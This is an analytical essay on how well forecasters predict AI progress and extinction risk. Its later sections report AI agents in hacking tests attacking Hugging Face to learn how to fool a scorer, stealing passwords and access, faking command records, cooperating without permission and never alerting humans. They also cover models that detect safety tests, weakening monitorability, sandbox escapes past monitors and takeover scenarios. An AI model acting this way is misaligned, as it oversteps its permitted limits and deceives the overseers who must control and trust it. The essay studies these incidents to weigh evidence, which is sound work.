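In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on tens of thousands of forecasts he had gathered from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They did best on questions about the next year, but were barely better than guessing three to five years ahead. Grace and colleagues cite this work in a warning about their own survey, because they know of no evidence that AI researchers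 are unusually good at forecasting.

Tetlock's later research was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. They called the top 2 percent each year superforecasters. If the superforecasters had only been lucky, nearly all would have dropped out of the top group the next year, but about 70 percent stayed in it. So forecasting skill is real, and a track record can reveal it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about a million settled questions from four platforms generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some areas where the stakes were high.

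However, most of the Good Judgment Project's questions concerned events less than a year away, while a forecast of extinction by 2100 covers more than 70 years. Researchers have rarely checked whether people who forecast well over a year also forecast well over decades. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed this as an open question, and counted anything beyond five years as long-term.

The few studies of distant forecasts suggest that accuracy falls with time and varies by subject. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes a study in which 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones did. Another study examined predictions made in 1967 about technology in the year 2000. About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with less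 than half of those about everything else.

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 of them, some decades old. Most commonly, people predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Experts and amateurs gave much the same answers, and both groups' predictions resembled earlier ones that had already failed. Anyone who knew this history in 2022 had good reason to discount bold claims about AI.

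### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored them and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on well-known tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

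| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The experts had given each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted both groups' views of AI progress equally should now favour the experts by that ratio. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

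2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1 would nearly settle which group understood AI progress better if the four results were independent. But improvements in language models lay behind all of them, so anyone who failed to foresee those improvements would get all four questions wrong. If the results count as one surprise, the odds are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts in both fields, which made their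 forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

Over all the questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts were within their own fields. The most accurate group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly where the third-worst person in a hundred would be. The superforecasters and the experts clearly knew something, but their overall scores give no reason to prefer one group to the other.

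Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule either. Many questions were easy for these rules because they asked about rare events that did not happen or about things that change slowly. Still, a person could have scored well just by extending trends, and that method cannot be used to forecast human extinction because there are no past human extinctions to form a trend.

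### Accuracy and views on extinction

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. As groups, the most and least accurate quarters of participants held roughly the same view of extinction risk, so short-run skill did not show which participants to trust on the long-run risks.

Perhaps short-run skill really has nothing to do with judging extinction. But 38 questions may also have measured skill too crudely to reveal a link. Suppose the correlation between forecasters' true skill and their estimates of extinction is 0.3, and that a score on 38 questions is so noisy that its correlation with true skill is only 0.5. The correlation that the institute should expect to see is then:

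0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

With 169 participants, chance alone can shift a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, so the institute could easily miss a real correlation of that size. It concludes only that short-run accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-run estimates to believe.

Participants also had to predict one another's forecasts, and those who were more accurate at this did give lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 0.4 percent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that people who can predict others' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments best.

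A more ordinary explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Most participants thought extinction unlikely, so a participant who made that assumption would predict the others' answers badly if their own estimate was 32 percent and well if it was 1 percent, whatever the real risk was. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who strongly believed in AI risk did overestimate how much risk others saw.

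Karger and colleagues also found that these people made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their beliefs when nobody can soon prove them wrong. That may be true, but someone with a correct theory could show the same pattern. An engineer who expects a dam to fail within fifty years would make ordinary forecasts about next month's water level.

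### Eighteen months of surprises

The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so newer ones are a fairer test of how people judge AI today. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Developments that company heads expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen.

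Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress, although he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the institute's panel expected. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

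Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5 percent chance that summer. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because forecasters using methods that work in other fields keep underestimating it.

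Todd's results are good evidence that many forecasters misjudged how fast AI would progress, but they cover a period in which progress accelerated, so anyone who expected acceleration was bound to look good. The results also include a success for more cautious forecasters, since most people, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

People who worry about catastrophe did fairly well in a separate survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who forecast the coming year. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to something "extremely bad" such as extinction. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The group was close on most other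 tests of AI's abilities, but expected only half the revenue that AI companies earned. It also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

This record shows that people who fear catastrophe can still judge the near future well. It can't show that they forecast better than sceptics, because no comparable group of sceptics took part. In the survey, people who expected those machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

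### Forecasters change their dates

The institute asked its panel about the longer term in an eighth wave of questions, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question, repeated from the previous summer, was how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of the people who answered both times changed their answer by no more than one point.

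The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10 percent on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median panelist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

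In 2022, the superforecasters expected AGI later than the experts did. By 2026 they expected it slightly sooner than the experts, but they were also more optimistic about AI. Seventy percent of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts. This shows that people can expect AGI early without being especially worried about it.

Some of the new forecasts soon began to look dated. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours among the panel's experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

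Some people with better records on AI have had to revise their forecasts too. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, AI 2027, in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. They found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the speed they had predicted, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50 percent chance of this before 2029. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Christiano now thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

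These revisions have changed direction over time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows a group of well-known forecasters, most of whom moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, almost everyone who changed their date moved it later, and from January to April 2026 everyone who changed theirs moved it earlier. Good forecasters should respond to news, but dates that swing back and forth like this are not yet reliable enough to show who knows when AGI will come.

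### From speed to danger

Even a perfect record of forecasting AI's abilities would not settle most of the dispute about extinction. If AI can cause a catastrophe only once it reaches AGI, the risk by 2050 is the chance of AGI by then multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given AGI. A sceptic and a worried forecaster could both see AI advance so quickly that they raise their chance of AGI by 2050 to 90 percent, and still disagree about the chance of catastrophe given AGI.

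| | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Chance of catastrophe, given AGI | Risk by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic before | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Sceptic after | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Worried forecaster before | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Worried forecaster after | 90% | 30% | 27% |

The sceptic was badly wrong about AGI and now sees nine times as much risk as before. But the worried forecaster still sees 30 times as much risk as the sceptic, because they disagree about what happens after AGI arrives. If AGI were certain, the sceptic would put the risk at only 1 percent and the worried forecaster would put it at 30 percent, and nothing has yet tested either estimate.

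Real forecasters differ in much the same way. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration thought powerful AI would almost certainly arrive this century, so showing that either side was wrong about this would hardly explain why their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ.

Faster progress raises the risk if people need time to learn how to control AI. The institute's panel assumed this when it put the risk by 2100 five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If the sceptic in the table accepted the same increase, the 1 percent would become 5 percent and the overall risk would be 4.5 percent. But this increase depends on a belief about how much time people need, which no test of AI's mathematical ability can confirm.

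A mistake about AI's speed might also reveal a fault in someone's reasoning that affects their other estimates. How much the mistake should count against those estimates depends on the reasons behind the forecast. Suppose a superforecaster doubted that AI would win gold at the Olympiad because new technology usually disappoints its enthusiasts, and doubts that AI will cause extinction for the same reason. The gold medal should make that person less confident that AI won't cause extinction. But a forecaster who doubts extinction because they expect companies to notice and fix a dangerous system has learned nothing from the Olympiad about whether companies will do that.

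In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some people predicted AI's abilities well simply by taking the trend lines on graphs seriously. Those trends cannot show what a superintelligence would want. Nardo says these people also predicted misalignment by reasoning about it. That would be more relevant to existential risk, but Nardo gives no examples.

Nardo's main evidence is a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. But he also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, and was mostly wrong about both. AI 2027 has a similar record. Its technical forecasts were roughly on track, but it wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. A catastrophe would depend partly on what governments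 and the public do, so these failures may be better evidence than the technical successes of how well anyone can forecast one.

Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested earlier systems about a year before, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The chance of catastrophe given AGI is also a conditional question, so a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to it. People may not share this weakness, but they have hardly any record on conditional questions.

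### What 2030 could add

The tournament's next questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If Bostrom says so, the evidence will favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

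Other questions are about employment in rich countries and software's share of the American economy. They will test the claim that AI's abilities spread slowly through society, which benchmark scores cannot do. Questions about nuclear weapons and deadly epidemics will let the institute see who is good at forecasting harm as well as progress, though not harm from AI.

The institute also hopes to learn whether the people who were most accurate over three years are still the most accurate over eight. If they aren't, there will be little reason to trust their forecasts for 2100. If they are, and they also agree about extinction, their view will deserve more weight than it does now. Relying on it would still mean extrapolating from eight years to nearly eighty, and from events that have happened before to one that hasn't.

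To build a track record that bears on the chance of catastrophe given AGI, forecasters would have to predict smaller failures and how people respond to them. For example, they could predict how often AI agents will break out of their test environments in the coming year, how long developers will take to notice, and whether a government will then change the law. Such questions could be answered every year, and both sides could make their forecasts before they knew whose theory the results would support.

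## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

AI systems have already failed in some of the smaller ways that forecasters might predict. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2023 debate, described the sceptics as unpersuaded by theory but willing to change their minds after real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Since then, AI agents have broken into a company's servers without anyone asking them to, and researchers have measured how often models break rules. This evidence has settled some questions that were theoretical in 2023, but it has done much less to settle whether AGI would cause a catastrophe, because that still requires reasoning from present systems to far more capable ones.

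### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Each agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In less than a week, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

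Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI was not running that check, so any of the agents could have passed by handing in the flag.

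The investigators know this from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. (Words such as "hope" describe that text and the agents' actions, and are not claims about feelings.) The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining passwords or computing infrastructure, and 21 showed a wish to help other agents. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely.

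Many agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening.

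The agents also learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small tests of this trick. The agents seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people.

### Whether this is what the sceptics asked for

In the 2023 debate, the question most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR would find a particular set of dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, and the break-in showed only some of those abilities.

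| Part of the question | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Copying themselves | No sign of it, though agents passed notes and unfinished work to other agents that OpenAI had launched |
| Acquiring resources | Yes, including stolen passwords, a customer's rented computing space and administrator access to an internal OpenAI system |
| Avoiding shutdown | No. The main coordinators all stopped by early on 12 July, probably because something outside ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later |
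| Doing so outside the laboratory | Partly. They attacked outside computers but ran on OpenAI's own |

The agents took data, which also does not meet the threshold in the 2023 question about cyberattacks that kill or injure at least a hundred people. So a sceptic who has not become more worried since July is not breaking a promise, at least as these questions were worded.

The evidence is stronger on the broader request for a demonstration of power-seeking. Hundreds of agents with different tasks sought the same passwords and access, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But their tasks all came from one test, and they all imagined the same scorer, so their goals were not very different. Their interest in power was also limited. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it found no connection to its own task.

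### Two readings of the attack

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found the incident far more alarming than she had expected. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) compares it with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. Compared with that cheating, she says, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. That operation might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. Once governments and armies depended on the company's systems, the agents could seize power over them too.

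Cotra's 50 percent is her impression of a distance that nobody has a way to measure. Her forecast of a hidden operation is more useful because people will soon be able to check it, unless the operation is hidden too well to detect. The later steps are conjecture. She supports them by pointing out that the agents barely tried to fool people and could easily have done so if that had been their aim, but the main dispute is over whether future agents will have that aim.

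LeCun blames the incident on badly designed containment. Other critics blame the test. Between 30 and 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, so many agents could not succeed honestly. One reader, commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called for OpenAI to retire the test because it combined impossible tasks with instructions to hack. Other conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they took orders from one another.

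A similar case supports the explanation based on impossible tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave a model a hacking task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system.

But this explanation is only partly reassuring, because people will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work, usually without realising it. A manager might ask an agent to fix a fault by Friday when the fault lies in another company's software. If impossible tasks reliably lead agents to break into things, the conditions that produced the July attack are not very artificial.

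A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that talk of "rogue agency" may be unnecessary, because the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish a task. That is probably the best short description of what happened, and it is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, since they do not expect dangerous AI to be malicious.

### Why an expected event changes little

Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by a number called the likelihood ratio. Here, that ratio is the chance of the July attack if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, divided by the chance of the attack if AI isn't.

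Both sides had reason to expect something like the July attack. A worried person might have expected agents to treat rules as obstacles, and a sceptic might have expected companies to be careless with new software. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already found that agents often broke their constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Suppose that both people thought an attack of this kind was 90 percent likely by the end of 2026, whether or not AI eventually causes a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio is then:

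0.9 / 0.9 = 1

A ratio of 1 leaves anyone's odds unchanged, so neither the sceptic, at 0.12 percent, nor the worried person, at 20 percent, should change their estimate. The table shows how both should respond to this ratio and to two others.

| Chance of the attack if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic moves to | Worried person moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
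| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.12% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.18% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 30 | 3.5% | 88% |

The last row describes people who thought agents would almost never do this unless AI was dangerous. Anyone who said so before July should now be much more worried.

There is also a limit on how much an expected event can raise anyone's estimate. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is:

old estimate × chance of the event if catastrophe is coming / overall chance of the event

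The middle term cannot be more than 1, so someone who gave the attack a 90 percent chance overall can raise an earlier estimate of 20 percent to at most about 22 percent (20 divided by 0.9). Someone who was that confident the attack would happen cannot consistently treat it as proof that they were right to worry.

One reader of the investigation wrote that people had predicted such behaviour long ago and that seeing it was terrifying. But the reader admitted that they hadn't predicted in detail how the agents would reason, or that any of this would happen in 2026. Cotra lists five things she got wrong beforehand, including the number of agents and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help others. Such details could justify a bigger change of mind than the attack alone.

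A finding can be surprising without being evidence for either side, though. Suppose that, on either view of the future, there was only a 1 percent chance that agents would be willing to sacrifice their own scores. The likelihood ratio would still be 1, so discovering this willingness would not favour either view. Only details that one view made more likely than the other should count. This is hard to judge fairly after the event, when each side can easily persuade itself that its theory implied what happened.

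### How often it happens

Two sets of figures published by Anthropic give very different impressions of how common such behaviour is.

In a separate hacking test by AISI, an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent. AISI had deliberately allowed the model internet access, and Anthropic had disabled its usual safeguards against hacking.

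The other count comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had got into outsiders' systems without permission, fewer than one per hundred million. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and it did have access.

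Both rates can be correct, because the large search included a huge number of tasks in which a model had no opportunity or reason to attack anyone. A writer could cite the 21 percent as cause for worry or the four in 481 million as reassurance. Neither figure is the chance that an agent doing ordinary work will break into something. Estimating that chance would require counting the ordinary tasks in which the agent had the opportunity.

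The large count may also be too low. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of tests that turned out to have internet access.

### A low risk that may not stay low

Anthropic also publishes assessments of the danger from its own models. In the August 2026 edition, it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They attributed less of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well.

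They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The models' limited abilities are good evidence that they were not about to cause a catastrophe in the summer of 2026, but not that AGI would be safe, because AGI by definition would not have those limits. If a model causes no harm only because it lacks the ability, its behaviour doesn't show whether the safeguards would contain a more capable system. Nor does this show that AGI would be dangerous, because alignment and safeguards might improve before it arrives.

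The limits of current AI systems may already be easing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence that each make it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. But these include experience with earlier models and an assessment of the new ones, and both could mislead in the same way if models behave better when someone is examining them. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the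 possibility that models' abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review of the section on misalignment "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it removed nothing.

### When a model suspects a test

How much a good test result proves depends partly on whether models can recognise the test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A test catches such models 60 percent of the time and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 1, and the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.10:

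0.10 / 1.10 = 9 percent

Now suppose that misaligned models usually recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 10 percent of them. The ratio becomes 0.9, and passing lowers the estimate only from 20 to about 18 percent. The same behaviour in the test is now very little evidence that the model is aligned.

This problem has become more pressing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

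The model suspected a test in 96 percent of tests, but that figure alone doesn't show it can tell a test from real work. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it would have no way to limit its bad behaviour to real work, and its good behaviour in tests might carry over. Researchers therefore need to compare how often it suspects a test in each setting. It would also help to know how the model acts when it suspects nothing, but finding out requires tests realistic enough to arouse no suspicion, and these get harder to build as models improve.

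Suspicion can also cause harm directly, because a model that mistakes the real world for a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. Claude's four intrusions happened in tests where it had been falsely told that nothing outside the test was real.

Developers can try to catch bad behaviour as it happens, usually by having one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Monitors have less to read when models can work out more without writing it down. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes,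 compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

The institute also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of the runs there:

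0.36 × 0.45 = 0.16

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The researchers asked for the escapes and had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result measures what the model can do when asked, not how often it would try to escape unprompted.

### From these systems to AGI

More capable systems could behave better or worse than an extrapolation from these cases would suggest. A more capable agent in the July test might have guessed that nobody was checking how it got the flag, submitted the flag and attacked no one. It might also have attacked Hugging Face and erased the evidence. Training methods will change too, partly in response to incidents like this one, so the agents of 2028 may differ from those of 2026 in more than ability.

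Some people who fear AGI do not base their case on how present systems behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. That position is consistent, and it means that good behaviour by today's models should not reassure him much. It also limits what he can conclude from bad behaviour, because if a theory of AGI predicts little about how weaker systems will act, their behaviour can do little to confirm or refute it.

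Sceptics who dismiss every incident because the system was only a prototype, or the test was badly designed, cannot then treat a year without incidents as proof of safety. Before looking at the evidence, both sceptics and those worried about existential risk need to say which behaviour in current systems they would count as a sign of how AGI will act, and why.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent". There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and training may have only taught models to do well on the alignment tests the companies report. Better methods could change this, but for now there is good reason to question even careful results.

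Doubters also have trouble checking the facts. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But OpenAI has closed off access to the main model from the July attack, so nobody can repeat the experiment with it. OpenAI also chose the period that the investigators could study and could redact their report. The investigators say they noted anything important that OpenAI withheld. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed that it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

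Even so, the main facts are well supported. Hugging Face was attacked, the agents' messages survive, and OpenAI and outside investigators agree about who did it. People now know that AI agents given hard or impossible tasks sometimes break rules they have recognised, cooperate without permission and interfere with their own records. They also know roughly how often some of this happens in particular hacking tests. It was reasonable to say in 2023 that such behaviour existed only in theory, but it would be wrong to say so today.

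Nobody has measured how often agents do such things in ordinary work, or whether better training would stop them. It is also conjecture that a system able to defeat humanity would try to, or that the people running it would notice too late. A sceptic and a worried person could agree on every figure from these studies, yet the sceptic could put the risk of extinction at 0.12 percent and the worried person at 20 percent.
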